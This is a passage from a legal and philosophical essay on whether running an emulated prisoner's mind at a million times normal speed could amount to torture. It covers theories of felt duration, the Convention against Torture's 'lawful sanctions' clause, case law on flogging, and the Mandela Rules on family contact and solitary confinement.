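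The claim that more frames of pain are worse than fewer needs an explanation. Mogensen points out that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results for such a mind. If its whole waking period counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second. Perhaps the number of frames matters because a mind with more of them feels brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out, and those peaks are disproportionately bad. But that wouldn't make a steady pain any worse.

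Or perhaps people are unconscious for short gaps between the frames, and a higher frame rate fills those gaps with more pain. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, this can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. A million-fold speed-up could therefore make a sentence a million times worse only if the gaps in ordinary human experience were about a million times as long as the frames. Somebody whose frames lasted a hundredth of a second would then be unconscious for nearly three hours between one frame and the next. Running an emulation faster would also presumably shrink the frames along with the gaps, so the share of each hour filled with pain would not rise. Even if it did, Mogensen says, the pain would be worse because it took up more clock time.

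The thesis credits Michael St. Jules with a way around the limit. If frames have no duration, one has to count them instead of adding up their lengths, and the count has no maximum. It isn't clear why anyone should believe that frames have no duration.

Lee doubts that a long stretch of experience has a felt length in addition to its length on the clock, which is what most people mean by felt duration. Lee thinks that experience consists of short units, each presenting a brief run of events all at once. A unit can present a sound as long or short, but an hour of units has no overall felt length. The rate at which information flows doesn't give it one either. Hearing divides time much more finely than vision, yet time doesn't pass more slowly in hearing, and closing one's eyes cuts off much information without making time speed up.

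Lee's account leaves only how long an experience seems, in retrospect, to have lasted, which he admits is uncomfortable. If two people, Quickly and Slowly, are both in steady pain for five minutes that seem longer to Slowly, their pain is still the same at every moment, so Lee concludes that there may be no relevant difference between the two pains themselves. By similar reasoning, five minutes of steady pain match 15 minutes moment for moment, so the argument threatens clock time as well as subjective time. He also accepts that making a pain seem short afterward would not make it less bad, and thinks that philosophers and economists may have to rethink the idea of an amount of pain. A court could hardly measure a sentence by the later impression, because O'Brien, with his implanted memory of 20 years in a cell, would then have served as long a sentence as a prisoner who had lived through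 them.

### The copies again

Mogensen still has to explain the case of the simulated copies, whose lives feel the same at every speed. He asks what it means for the copies' experiences to be indistinguishable. If we compare two copies at the same clock time, their experiences are often wildly different. If we compare them at the same stage of life, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure. If any one-to-one matching of moments will do, we can pair each moment t of a steady one-second pain with the moment 2t of a steady two-second pain, so the two pains count as indistinguishable even though the longer one is surely worse.

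This shows that indistinguishable experiences need not be equally bad. It is a weaker objection to the subjective-time principle, because at normal speed a mind in pain for two seconds also goes through twice as many mental steps as one in pain for one second. A defender of the principle can say that the copies' lives are equally bad because the same steps occur in each.

Mogensen also has a reply to that, at least where the steps are computations. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. Mogensen thinks it doesn't follow that time makes no difference to a mind that works by computation, because experience takes time even though the model leaves it out. When the working-paper version, *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2023), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Michael answered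 that the argument for ignoring speed doesn't depend on computers. He said that if two identical brains went through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, any plausible theory should count their pleasures and pains equally. Mogensen replied that he was only rejecting one reason for believing this, not trying to prove it false.

Another commenter pointed out that slowing a processor's clock lengthens the pauses between steps but doesn't slow the signals inside the chip. If the emulation feels nothing during the pauses, the slow run contains no more pain than the fast one. This is a strong argument for treating the two runs alike, though shortening the pauses could speed up a given chip only so far.

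Mogensen's paper is more successful as a challenge than as a refutation. He does not prove that a better theory of felt duration is impossible, and he offers no positive argument for clock time. He also gives some credence to the view that neither felt duration nor clock time matters in itself.

### Schukraft's estimate

In a report on animals that Mogensen calls a huge inspiration for his own paper, Schukraft put the chance that morally relevant differences in subjective time exist across species at about 70%. He meant that for at least half of their waking lives, some animals have rates of experience at least twice as fast as some others.

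Schukraft based this on human reports of slowed time, on differences in behavior and nervous systems, and on how finely animals' senses divide up time. A flickering light looks steady to humans above about 60 flashes per second. The threshold is 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times faster than the largest. Schukraft identified 13 such measures and estimated from them that typical rates of experience vary at most 100-fold across species, with humans near the middle. Songbirds and honeybees may have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans.

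The evidence is indirect, and a fast reflex may involve no experience at all. In *Research Summary*, Schukraft calls the field "quite speculative" and notes that only a handful of studies have tried to measure these differences directly in humans, and none in other animals. He thought new experiments could push his estimate below 50% or above 90%.

Mogensen's own figure is between 10% and 30%, though he doesn't hold it firmly. He doubts that differences in animals' rates matter morally, but he is no more skeptical than Schukraft that the differences exist. For an emulation, the prison would set the rate, so nobody would need flicker tests to work it out. The remaining disagreement is about whether the rate matters, which data on bees and birds can't settle.

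### What "four years" would mean

If subjective duration doesn't count, a court can't make a punishment harsher by speeding up the prisoner a million times. The sentence of 1,000 subjective years would be about as bad as a night in a cell.

If suffering is measured by the outside clock, the emulation that experiences six months while 50 years pass outside would have suffered for 50 years, despite having had only six months' worth of nights, meals and thoughts. That is at least as hard to believe as anything in the principle. A prison term is also a series of experiences rather than one steady pain. The sped-up prisoner would wake up in a cell about 365,000 times, and it is natural to think that those mornings add up, although Mogensen could reply that each disappointment is a million times shorter than usual. Some losses do depend on how much time passes outside. A prisoner who wants to see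 a child grow up misses almost nothing in nine hours, however fast the prison runs.

A court unsure which theory was right could not treat the speed-up as harmless. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that subjective duration counts in full, the nine-hour sentence would still carry an expected punishment of about 100 years.

If subjective duration does count, a statutory term of "four years" does not determine how long an emulation's punishment lasts. Four calendar years could contain 4,000 years of experience or four million, depending on the hardware, and a technician who upgraded the computer halfway through would lengthen the punishment. Counting subjective years instead would keep the punishment the same at any speed, but the release date would depend on the speed. A legislature would have to specify which kind of year it meant and, if it meant calendar years, how fast the emulation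 may run.

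## What makes a sanction lawful under the Convention Against Torture

Suppose a legislature allowed sentences of up to 1,000 subjective years at a speed-up factor of a million. A judge who imposed such a sentence would be applying valid national law, but it would still be unclear whether the sentence was a "lawful sanction" under Article 1 of the Convention. The drafters never settled whether a sanction has to satisfy only national law or international law as well. The dispute has mostly been about flogging and amputation, which several states allow in their criminal codes.

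### How the clause lost its condition

The clause is older than the Convention. In December 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against torture which, as Karapetyan (2016) explains in *A Recurring Phenomenon*, contained the first definition of the term. The definition left out suffering from lawful sanctions, but only where the sanctions were consistent with the Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners, a set of UN prison standards from 1955. (The UN revised them in 2015, and most people now call them the Mandela Rules.)

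Sweden kept this condition in the draft it proposed for a binding treaty. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Question of the Human Rights of All Persons Subjected to Any Form* (1978) summarizes the comments that fourteen governments made on the draft. The Soviet Union wanted a clear line between measures that states can legitimately apply to offenders and punishments too cruel to accept. France wanted to separate legitimate penalties from treatment that tortures people through violent physical pain or extreme mental suffering. The United States supported an exemption because it thought it "inappropriate and politically unacceptable" to use the treaty against one culture's punishments when another culture disapproved of them. But it also wanted the definition of torture to include some punishments that a state imposed under its own law.

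Karapetyan describes two more proposals, from the International Association of Penal Law and from Denmark. Each version put a different condition on the sanctions it exempted:

| Version | Exempted sanctions must be |
| --- | --- |
| 1975 declaration and Sweden's first draft | Consistent with the Standard Minimum Rules |
| International Association of Penal Law | Not cruel, inhuman or degrading |
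| Denmark | Consistent with international rules on treating people deprived of their liberty |
| United States | Not "in flagrant disregard of accepted international standards" |
| The Convention as adopted | Lawful, with no further condition |

The working group that negotiated the Convention accepted a revised Swedish draft that put no condition on the lawful-sanctions clause. The clause already appears in this form in the group's 1982 report, which UVA Law has put online.

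Karapetyan takes two explanations for the deletion of the reference to the Standard Minimum Rules from earlier histories of the negotiations. According to Ahcene Boulesbaa, some states objected to the reference because the Rules were not binding, and naming them in a treaty would have made them look binding. Chris Ingelse writes that the deletion made states willing to ratify if they had worried that the Rules might interfere with corporal punishment under Islamic law.

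Boulesbaa's explanation covers only the reference to the Rules. Denmark's wording named no particular document, and the penal lawyers' wording used terms from the Convention's own title, so neither would have made a non-binding text look binding. The drafters adopted neither, which suggests that some of them wanted to leave the clause's meaning open. Participants at a 2001 seminar of experts, summarized in the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Definition of Torture* (2001), recalled that Arab countries had insisted on the exception. Sweden's draft had contained an exception from the start, so this insistence may better explain why the condition is missing than why the clause exists. One participant also remembered that, during the drafting, somebody asked Amnesty International's national sections to check that "lawful" meant lawful by international norms. Any check they made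 did not lead to a clear answer in the text. Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, who both took part in the negotiations and later wrote a handbook on the Convention, concluded that the drafters had not clearly resolved the point.

The original condition would have had a limited effect. Rule 31 of the Standard Minimum Rules banned corporal punishment, dark cells and all cruel, inhuman or degrading punishments, but only as punishments for breaking prison discipline. Karapetyan doubts that the Rules apply to a flogging that a court orders as a sentence. They would also have been poorly suited to judging the length of a prison term, since they deal with how prisons treat people once inside. The penal lawyers' wording would have made much more difference, because no punishment that amounted to ill-treatment could then have been a lawful sanction.

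### Whose law decides

On the simplest reading, a sanction is lawful if the state's own law authorizes it. In 1997 Nigel Rodley, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, attributed this view to a few governments and legal experts, who argued from it that flogging people under a valid statute is not torture. In a handbook quoted on the forum Law Stack Exchange (2023), the World Organisation Against Torture treats the question as unresolved. Citing the legal scholar Johan van der Vyver, it accepts that the lawful-sanctions exception may exempt even the cruelest treatment if domestic law authorizes it.

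Some states that don't use corporal punishment have also favored this approach. The Association for the Prevention of Torture reports that the United Kingdom defended a law under which "lawful authority" could excuse someone who inflicted pain as punishment. The British government thought the law of the place where the punishment happened should decide what counted as lawful authority. The Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the Convention, criticized this position.

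The drafting history is the best argument for the domestic-law reading. The negotiators considered several wordings that referred to international standards and chose one that did not. This reading also gives "lawful" its everyday meaning, since people normally judge whether a prison sentence is lawful by the law of the country concerned.

If the lawful-sanctions clause refers to national law, a government could take almost any official punishment out of the definition of torture by passing a statute. The same whipping would be torture in one country and not in another, and the parties would have agreed on a definition that each of them could rewrite. This is a better objection than the one critics often raise, that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. That rule doesn't fully answer the argument, because a state relying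 on the clause is claiming that the treaty itself refers to national law, so there is no breach to justify. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must also start from a treaty's words, context and purpose, and use its drafting history only as a supplement.

Most writers on the clause therefore hold that a sanction must be lawful under both national and international law. Andrew Byrnes, a human rights lawyer quoted in Case Matrix Network's guide to international crimes, calls this the better view. The same guide quotes the Special Rapporteur's report for 1988, which concluded that international law "ultimately determines" whether a practice is lawful. The experts at the 2001 seminar agreed unanimously that states are not free to decide for themselves what the clause covers. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, also applies both national and international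 standards, including the Mandela Rules, in its guide to preventing torture.

This reading gives the Convention the same meaning for all its parties. It also gives the clause an effect, because the clause stops prisoners from claiming that an ordinary, properly run prison term is torture. But the reading works only if international law on punishment is clear enough to apply. Some of the seminar's participants pointed out that states disagreed about which sanctions international law forbids. They gave the example of the death penalty, which European states were moving to abolish altogether while other states continued to carry it out. A court could easily apply the both-laws test to flogging, on which there are many rulings, but it would have much less confidence in applying the test to a penalty that no treaty or judgment mentions.

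Rodley set out a narrower test in his report to the United Nations (1997). He argued that the clause must refer to sanctions "widely accepted as legitimate by the international community", such as imprisonment, which almost all penal systems use. Imprisonment, however unpleasant, is a lawful sanction as long as it meets basic international standards such as the Standard Minimum Rules. Rodley excluded stoning, flogging and amputation. He noted that they would unquestionably be unlawful if an interrogator inflicted them on a detainee, and he could not accept that a statute, an administrative rule or a judge's order made them lawful.

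He gave two arguments against relying on domestic authorization. One is that the definition of torture lists punishment among its purposes. If proper enactment were enough to make a punishment lawful, any physical punishment, however cruel, would escape the definition once a state had put it into law. It would be strange to list punishment as a purpose of torture and then let every government exempt its own punishments.

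This argument is strong but not conclusive. A defender of the domestic-law reading can answer that "punishing" would still cover many acts, such as police beating a suspect in a cell because they think he is guilty. Article 1 mentions punishing people for acts they are only suspected of committing, which sounds more like this kind of abuse than a sentence after a trial.

Rodley's other argument starts from the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, which remains in force whatever the lawful-sanctions clause excludes. He could not see what that ban referred to if it did not cover punishments like flogging and amputation. Cruel, inhuman or degrading punishments are by definition unlawful, so they "can hardly qualify" as lawful sanctions under Article 1.

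Anyone who reads "lawful" as lawful under national law will reject the last step, because a punishment can violate Article 16 and still be lawful under a national criminal code. Even on that reading, Article 16 would still require the state to prevent the punishment, so the remaining dispute is over whether it counts as torture. That classification matters because the Convention expressly rules out war and public emergency as excuses for torture and requires states to make torture a crime. Karapetyan notes that some governments have admitted to cruel or degrading conduct while denying torture, on the theory that only the ban on torture is absolute.

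Rodley also considered the objection that Islamic law requires corporal punishment. He claimed no competence in religious law, but observed that Islamic scholars disagree widely about what Islamic law requires of states. He also noted that the overwhelming majority of member states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference had no corporal punishment in their laws.

Rodley's test and the both-laws reading agree on flogging. They could give different results for a new punishment, which might break no existing rule of international law but could hardly be widely accepted if no state had ever used it. A government could answer that it was only imprisoning the offender, and imprisonment is Rodley's example of an accepted sanction.

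Manfred Nowak, who was Special Rapporteur some years after Rodley, went furthest. In a commentary on the Convention that he published with Elizabeth McArthur in 2008, he wrote that the clause "has no scope of application and must simply be ignored". (The second edition, edited by Nowak, Birk and Monina, came out in 2019. Individual authors are responsible for its chapters, so nobody should assume that its account of Article 1 is Nowak's own.)

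Celso Coracini reached much the same conclusion in a 2006 article quoted on Law Stack Exchange. He argued that if the lawful-sanctions clause exempts only treatment of prisoners that meets international standards, it has no effect, because such treatment would not break the ban anyway. He called the clause "potentially a useless provision" and thought interpreters should disregard it.

Lawyers are usually reluctant to conclude that a phrase in a treaty has no effect, especially one that states negotiated over. Karapetyan offers a reason to give the lawful-sanctions clause some effect. She writes that a prison sentence can have serious psychological consequences, though it's hard to see how lawful imprisonment could be torture. An official imposes the sentence deliberately, as a punishment, and for some prisoners the suffering is severe. Without the clause, a lawyer could fairly easily fit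 an ordinary life sentence into the definition of torture. Karapetyan concludes that the clause still has a use for imprisonment, but that states can't use it to justify corporal punishment. This seems more convincing than ignoring the clause. It also means that the clause matters most for imprisonment, where much depends on which suffering is "inherent in" the sanction.

### What states declared when they joined

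A state that joins a treaty can make a reservation, which changes its obligations, or a declaration, which explains how it understands them. A statement that limits the state's obligations is a reservation whatever the state calls it, and international law prohibits reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The United Nations treaty record includes several statements about the lawful-sanctions clause or the definition of torture that contains it.

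| State | Joined | What it declared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luxembourg | 1987 | It recognizes only sanctions accepted by both national and international law |
| Netherlands | 1988 | Sanctions must be lawful under national law and also under international law |
| United States | 1994 | "Sanctions" includes penalties imposed by courts and other enforcement actions authorized by US law, but a state could not use its domestic sanctions to defeat the Convention's purpose |
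| Botswana | 2000 | Torture means the treatment and punishment prohibited by section 7 of its constitution |
| United Arab Emirates | 2012 | Suffering from sanctions that are lawful under national law is neither torture nor ill-treatment |
| Laos | 2012 | Torture means torture as defined in both national and international law |

The United Arab Emirates took the domestic-law reading further than the Convention's text allows by extending the exception to Article 16. At least ten European governments objected. Germany called the declaration an impermissible reservation, and Belgium complained that a general reference to national law left other states unable to tell what the Emirates had agreed to. Norway's objection is the most useful for interpreting the clause, because in it Norway also stated its understanding that "lawful sanctions" must be lawful under both international and national law.

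None of the objecting states refused treaty relations with the Emirates. Norway, Finland and the Czech Republic declared that the Convention applied between them and the Emirates without the benefit of the reservation, so in their view the Emirates must follow the ordinary text. A ruling on this would be hard to get because the Emirates also opted out of the Committee's power to investigate systematic torture and out of the procedure for taking disputes between states to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

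Under the declarations by Luxembourg and the Netherlands, a sanction is exempt only if it is lawful under both national and international law, so more conduct counts as torture. The declaration by Laos is similarly worded but requires torture itself to meet both a national and an international definition. This has the opposite effect, because a state could avoid the ban by defining torture narrowly at home. Austria, Germany, Ireland, Italy and several others objected that Laos had made the treaty depend on its own legislation.

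The US position is between the domestic-law and both-laws readings. It starts from what US law authorizes but sets a limit that US law cannot change. The US statement does not define that limit. The Netherlands reserved its position because it found the wording not clear enough, and Sweden said that none of the US understandings relieved the United States of its obligations, according to *Reservations and Declarations*, a collection of the US statements and the responses to them.

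US extradition regulations, quoted on Law Stack Exchange, instead recognize sanctions authorized by law provided that the state did not adopt them "in order to defeat" the Convention's purpose. This test depends on why the state adopted a sanction rather than on what the sanction does. A legislature that introduced an appalling punishment because it sincerely believed criminals deserved it might pass this test but fail the one in the original statement.

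The United States made two other statements that bear on prison sentences. It accepted Article 16 only as far as the US Constitution already prohibits cruel, unusual and inhumane treatment or punishment, and Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden objected to that. It also said that mental suffering amounts to torture only if it involves "prolonged mental harm" from certain causes, including procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality". In 1994, no one had to decide whether harm could count as prolonged if it lasted nine hours by the clock but much longer in the prisoner's experience.

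Most parties made no comment on the clause. St. Lucia, which joined in February 2026, opted out of the Committee's investigations and the disputes procedure but did not qualify the definition. Saudi Arabia had done the same in 1997, although its courts order floggings and amputations. Qatar first reserved against any interpretation incompatible with Islamic law, and has since replaced this with a limited reservation concerning Articles 1 and 16. The silence of the other parties is weak evidence of their views, because a government might have said nothing either because it accepted international limits or because it thought the clause already protected its own punishments.

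### Corporal punishment as the test

Several governments have had to defend whippings before international bodies, and some argued that their own law allowed them. The four best-known cases arose under treaties that have no lawful-sanctions clause. The decisions therefore don't interpret the clause directly, but they show how much weight the bodies gave that argument. The details come from Karapetyan.

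*Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978) concerned a 15-year-old schoolboy whom a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced to a birching. A policeman made him take down his trousers and underpants and then birched him, leaving his skin sore for about ten days. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was degrading punishment but not torture. It objected that the violence was institutional and that the authorities had treated a person in their power as an object. The punishment's official character was therefore part of what made it wrong, although a state that reads "lawful" as lawful under domestic law would cite that character in its favor.

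*Osbourne v. Jamaica* (2000) came before the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A Jamaican court had sentenced a man to 15 years in prison and ten strokes with a tamarind switch for robbery and illegal possession of firearms. Jamaica's only defense was that its constitution permitted the whipping. The Committee held that the whipping sentence violated the Covenant however brutal the crime, and that imposing it was a violation even if it was never carried out. The second holding would help anyone challenging a sentence that takes only a few hours to complete.

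*Doebbler v. Sudan* (2003) concerned students whom Sudanese authorities had given 25 to 40 lashes for public order offenses, including dressing improperly. The authorities lashed them in public with a plastic whip and no doctor present, leaving permanent scars. Sudan argued that its criminal law justified the punishment. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights answered that governments have no right to use physical violence against individuals for offenses, since this would be "tantamount to sanctioning State sponsored torture". It called on Sudan to abolish the penalty.

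The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made the clearest ruling in *Caesar v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2005). A court had sentenced Caesar to 20 years in prison and 15 strokes of the cat-o'-nine-tails for attempted rape. Officials tied him naked to a metal frame and flogged him with a doctor present, and he then spent two months in the infirmary. The judges considered his particular treatment, including his anguish during the long wait for the flogging, but they also held that flogging in general is a form of torture. They found it incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights even though national law permitted it.

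The same broad kind of penalty was thus classed as degrading punishment in 1978 and as torture in 2005, although the floggings in the later cases were also much more severe. National law did not justify the punishment in any of these cases. The Human Rights Committee's general approach resembles the both-laws reading, since it assesses sanctions under national and international law and gives priority to international law where they conflict.

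The Committee against Torture has to apply the lawful-sanctions clause, but for years it avoided explaining it. In 1989 Mexico's delegation did not answer the Committee's questions about an exemption for legitimate sanctions in Mexican law, and the Committee did not press the matter. In 1990 the Netherlands asked the Committee's members what the clause meant and received no reply. The Committee could avoid the issue by criticizing punishments under Article 16 instead. In 1996 it told China that some methods of execution might breach Article 16, even though Chinese law allowed them. In 2001 it found that corporal punishment in Zambia violated the same article, regardless of the cane length specified in the country's Prison Act.

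Saudi Arabia's delegation told the Committee in 2002 that floggings and amputations took place under judicial and medical supervision, and that the authorities considered the offender's health. The Committee concluded that these punishments were "not in conformity with the Convention", without saying which article they broke. In 2016, the Committee called on Saudi Arabia to abolish all such punishments because "they amount to torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment".

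The Committee's use of the word "torture" matters because Saudi law authorized the floggings. If domestic authorization were enough to make a sanction lawful, the clause would have excluded the floggings from the definition of torture, and the Committee could have objected only under Article 16. Its conclusion therefore makes sense only if the domestic-law reading is wrong. But the Committee did not interpret the clause explicitly or indicate whether it preferred the both-laws reading, Rodley's or Nowak's. Its findings are also not legally binding, though they carry considerable weight.

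By November 2024 the Committee had made 114 observations or recommendations on corporal punishment to 86 states. It first focused mainly on criminal penalties but later turned more often to schools, other institutions and homes, so the total overstates how often it has dealt with court-ordered punishment.

All this is strong evidence that a state cannot make flogging a lawful sanction just by legislating for it. It is weaker evidence about a punishment that involves no blows or wounds, because the European and African decisions in particular rely on the wrong of official physical violence. A state that ran an emulation too fast would not be using physical violence, though it would have the prisoner even more completely in its power than the policeman on the Isle of Man did.

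### The clause in two other treaties

The Organization of American States adopted its own torture convention in 1985, a year after the UN's. According to Karapetyan, it also exempts lawful measures, but not the acts and methods that its definition of torture prohibits. A government therefore cannot exempt a prohibited method by writing it into a statute.

The condition may be so strong that the exemption has no effect, because it denies protection to any measure that involves prohibited acts, and other measures don't need protection. Coracini saw the same problem in the UN clause if "lawful" is read to mean lawful under international standards. But the American drafters at least stated their choice in the text, while the UN's drafters left later readers to argue over it.

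The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, repeats the UN's lawful-sanctions clause almost exactly in its definition of torture as a crime against humanity. Since the Statute deals with individuals' guilt, the clause could determine whether a prison governor or a minister goes to prison. In a 1999 commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, Machteld Boot takes "lawful" to mean lawful under international law, or under national law consistent with it. She adds that a state's authorization does not protect people from criminal responsibility for torture.

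Case Matrix Network follows this approach in its guide for people working on such cases. It advises them to look for evidence that the sanction had a basis in national law and was consistent with international law and standards, and to check whether anything other than the lawful sanction contributed to the suffering. A prosecutor could then accept that a prison sentence was lawful and still argue that the pain came from something officials had added to it.

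## Which suffering is inherent in imprisonment

The lawful-sanctions clause in the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* exempts pain or suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to" a lawful sanction. Imprisonment is the standard example of such a sanction, as Rodley wrote in his report to the United Nations, so a government that sped up an emulated prisoner could say that it was only imprisoning somebody. But the clause would exempt the prisoner's suffering only if it was linked to the sentence in one of those ways.

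Suffering arises only from a sanction when nothing else causes it. A prisoner who misses being free suffers because of the sentence, while one who has been beaten suffers because of the guard. This test depends on how the sanction is defined. If a court orders "1,000 years at a million times normal speed", the government could claim that all the resulting suffering arises only from the order. By the same reasoning, an order for "ten years with daily beatings" would exempt the beatings from the torture ban. To avoid this, one has to define the sanction by its kind, as imprisonment, and then ask whether the speed is part of imprisonment or an addition to it.

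Suffering is inherent in a sanction if nobody could impose the sanction without it. A prison has to stop people from leaving, and most people find that hard to bear. A prison could in principle avoid incidental suffering, which is a by-product of things it has good reason to do, such as searching cells or locking doors at night.

Case Matrix Network's guide splits this part of the definition into two alternative elements for prosecutors: the suffering did not arise only from lawful sanctions and was not inherent in them, or it did not arise only from them and was not incidental to them. Taken literally, the "or" would let a prosecutor succeed over suffering that was incidental to lawful sanctions but not inherent in them. The clause plainly exempts such suffering, so a prosecutor should have to show that the suffering did not arise only from lawful sanctions and was neither inherent in them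 nor incidental to them.

### The suffering that prison may not add

The words "inherent" and "incidental" also appear together in the Mandela Rules, the UN General Assembly's revised *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016). Under Rule 3, cutting people off from the outside world is painful in itself because it takes away their liberty. The prison system must therefore not "aggravate the suffering inherent in such a situation", except "as incidental to justifiable separation or the maintenance of discipline".

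Rule 3 helps interpret the Convention because it permits incidental suffering only when it results from a measure with a legitimate purpose. Under the rule, a prison may keep violent prisoners apart even if this makes some of them lonelier, but it may not make people lonelier as an end in itself.

Although the Rules are not binding, *Torture laid bare* (2017) treats them as a baseline for measuring allegations of torture.

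The European Court of Human Rights has a similar test, which does bind the states under its jurisdiction. *Kudła v. Poland* (2000) concerned a man with chronic depression who spent about three years in custody, mostly awaiting trial. He attempted suicide twice during that time and complained that the authorities had not treated him properly. The court held that the way a state carries out detention must not cause hardship "exceeding the unavoidable level of suffering inherent in detention". The state must also protect prisoners' health and well-being, given the practical demands of imprisonment.

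He lost on this complaint. From early 1995 a psychiatrist had examined him at least once a month. The court accepted that detention may have made his distress worse, but did not think his treatment had been severe enough to violate the ban. So a prison can make somebody suffer more than the average inmate without violating the European Convention. The court also noted that it had called some treatment inhuman partly because the treatment was premeditated and went on "for hours at a stretch". A 1,000-year sentence run at a million times normal speed would meet that description even by the outside clock, since it would last almost nine hours.

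### Ten years in five minutes

Two hypothetical prison sentences help to separate the effects of speed from those of length. In both, a court sentences an emulation that runs at a speed-up factor of a million. A term of ten subjective years takes a little over five minutes, and a term of 1,000 subjective years takes about nine hours. Subjective duration is assumed here to count, although Mogensen doubts that it does.

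Both prisoners lose their liberty for the whole of their subjective term. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an emulation named Emma, whom a fictional company confines to its research center and a series of virtual environments. Emma eventually tries to escape only rarely, but the paper argues that the constant security measures severely restrict her freedom even when she isn't testing them. The ten-year prisoner's freedom is likewise restricted every day of the sentence. This is an ordinary loss of liberty, and ten years is an ordinary term for a serious crime.

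In some ways the five-minute sentence is much less harsh than an ordinary one. A man who goes to prison for ten years when his daughter is four comes home to a fourteen-year-old. The emulation's daughter would still be four and might not have noticed that her father was away. His parents would still be alive, his job would still be open and his friends would not have lost touch. Human prisoners normally lose all this during a long sentence, and many of them might well choose the five minutes.

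The father would still spend ten years missing his daughter, though almost no time would pass for her, and the speed would make it almost impossible to stay in touch. Mandela Rule 58 gives prisoners regular contact with family and friends through letters, calls and visits, and Rule 43 stops prisons from banning family contact even as a punishment for misconduct. At a factor of a million, the prisoner would wait 1.9 years for a reply that took a relative one minute, and a one-second pause on the telephone would last eleven and a half days.

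Human oversight would fail for the same reason. Under Rule 56, prisoners can bring a complaint to the director or a member of staff every day, but each of this prisoner's subjective days would last less than a tenth of a second. By the time an inspector had read the complaint, the sentence would probably be over.

The prison could solve most of this by slowing the prisoner to normal speed when someone visited. One hour-long visit per subjective month would come to 120 hours over the ten years, so the sentence would take five days instead of five minutes. The family would need breaks, since each visit would otherwise start 2.6 seconds after the last one ended. The same schedule would stretch the 1,000-year sentence from nine hours to about 500 days. A state that refused these visits would be choosing speed over the prisoner's family ties, and the resulting isolation would be hard to call unavoidable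 under the test in *Kudła v. Poland*.

The ten-year sentence would impose little beyond the loss of liberty if the prisoner had visits, proper oversight and decent company inside, but decent company is not guaranteed.

### A mind faster than its surroundings

Luke Davies objected on the Practical Ethics blog that the time-slowing pill would confine prisoners to their own thoughts, because nothing outside could keep up with a faster mind.

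His argument would be much stronger for an emulation in an ordinary cell, connected to the world through a camera and a robot body. If the emulation ran at a million times normal speed, a door that opens in one second would seem to take eleven and a half days. The prisoner could think but in practice could neither move nor talk to anyone. An ordinary prison sentence takes away the freedom to leave but still lets the prisoner do other things.

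Davies accepted that the argument would fail if the prisoner's power to act sped up too, although he thought this would be enhancing prisoners, not punishing them more severely. A simulated prison could speed up that power by running at the same speed as its inmates. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a thought experiment about the value of emulated lives, similarly assumes emulations living in an isolated computer, in surroundings so rich that they seem to be dealing with many other people in an interesting world. A prisoner in such a world could walk around a yard, work and have conversations. This would hardly be an enhancement, because everything within reach would seem to move at the usual pace and the prisoner couldn't use the extra speed outside.

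So the reply to Davies succeeds, provided the prisoner has somebody to talk to. If the other people in the simulation seem real but have no experiences, the prisoner only appears to have company. *Replication Ethics* mentions the objection that a life deceived in this way would have no value, and answers that one can imagine emulating a community large enough to remove the worry. Other convicts serving similar terms could provide some of that community, but emulated guards, teachers and doctors would have to spend long stretches of their own lives at the same speed. If the state created conscious beings just to be companions for the prisoner and never let them out, they would be in Emma's position. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* concludes that confining her wrongs her, because she is innocent.

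### Fifteen days in 1.3 seconds

A sentence served without company is solitary confinement. The Mandela Rules define this as confinement for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and call it prolonged when it lasts more than 15 consecutive days. They ban prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement, and allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and subject to independent review. Rule 45 also prohibits imposing it because of a prisoner's sentence, so a court that ordered even a short term in an empty simulation would break the Rules.

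For a digital mind running a million times faster than real time, 15 subjective days pass in 1.3 seconds, too little time for an independent reviewer to open the file. A two-second fault that cut the prisoner off from everyone else would last 23 subjective days, so a prison could exceed the 15-day limit by accident.

If isolation is harmful because of what it is like to live through, the Rules' limit on solitary confinement has to be measured in subjective time. A government might insist that the Rules mean calendar days, but no one who wanted to protect prisoners' minds could have intended the result. An emulation that spent 1,000 subjective years alone would not have been in solitary confinement for even one day, because the sentence would take less than nine hours and the definition requires 22 hours a day.

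Courts have been less strict than the Mandela Rules. In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that a long period of solitary confinement was not ill-treatment, because France had good reason to see the prisoner as a security risk and to stop him from communicating with other detainees. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2002 that solitary confinement is not torture in itself, but can be if it causes severe suffering and officials use it for a prohibited purpose. Neither decision rules out isolation that protects someone. Keeping an emulation alone in a simulation would be hard to defend on this ground, since the state could give it harmless company without putting it in the same building as anyone else.

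### A thousand years of ordinary days

Now suppose that the 1,000-year prisoner has company, visits, work and medical care, and that each day is no worse than a day in a decent human prison. The government could argue that all of the prisoner's suffering comes from loss of liberty and is therefore inherent in imprisonment.

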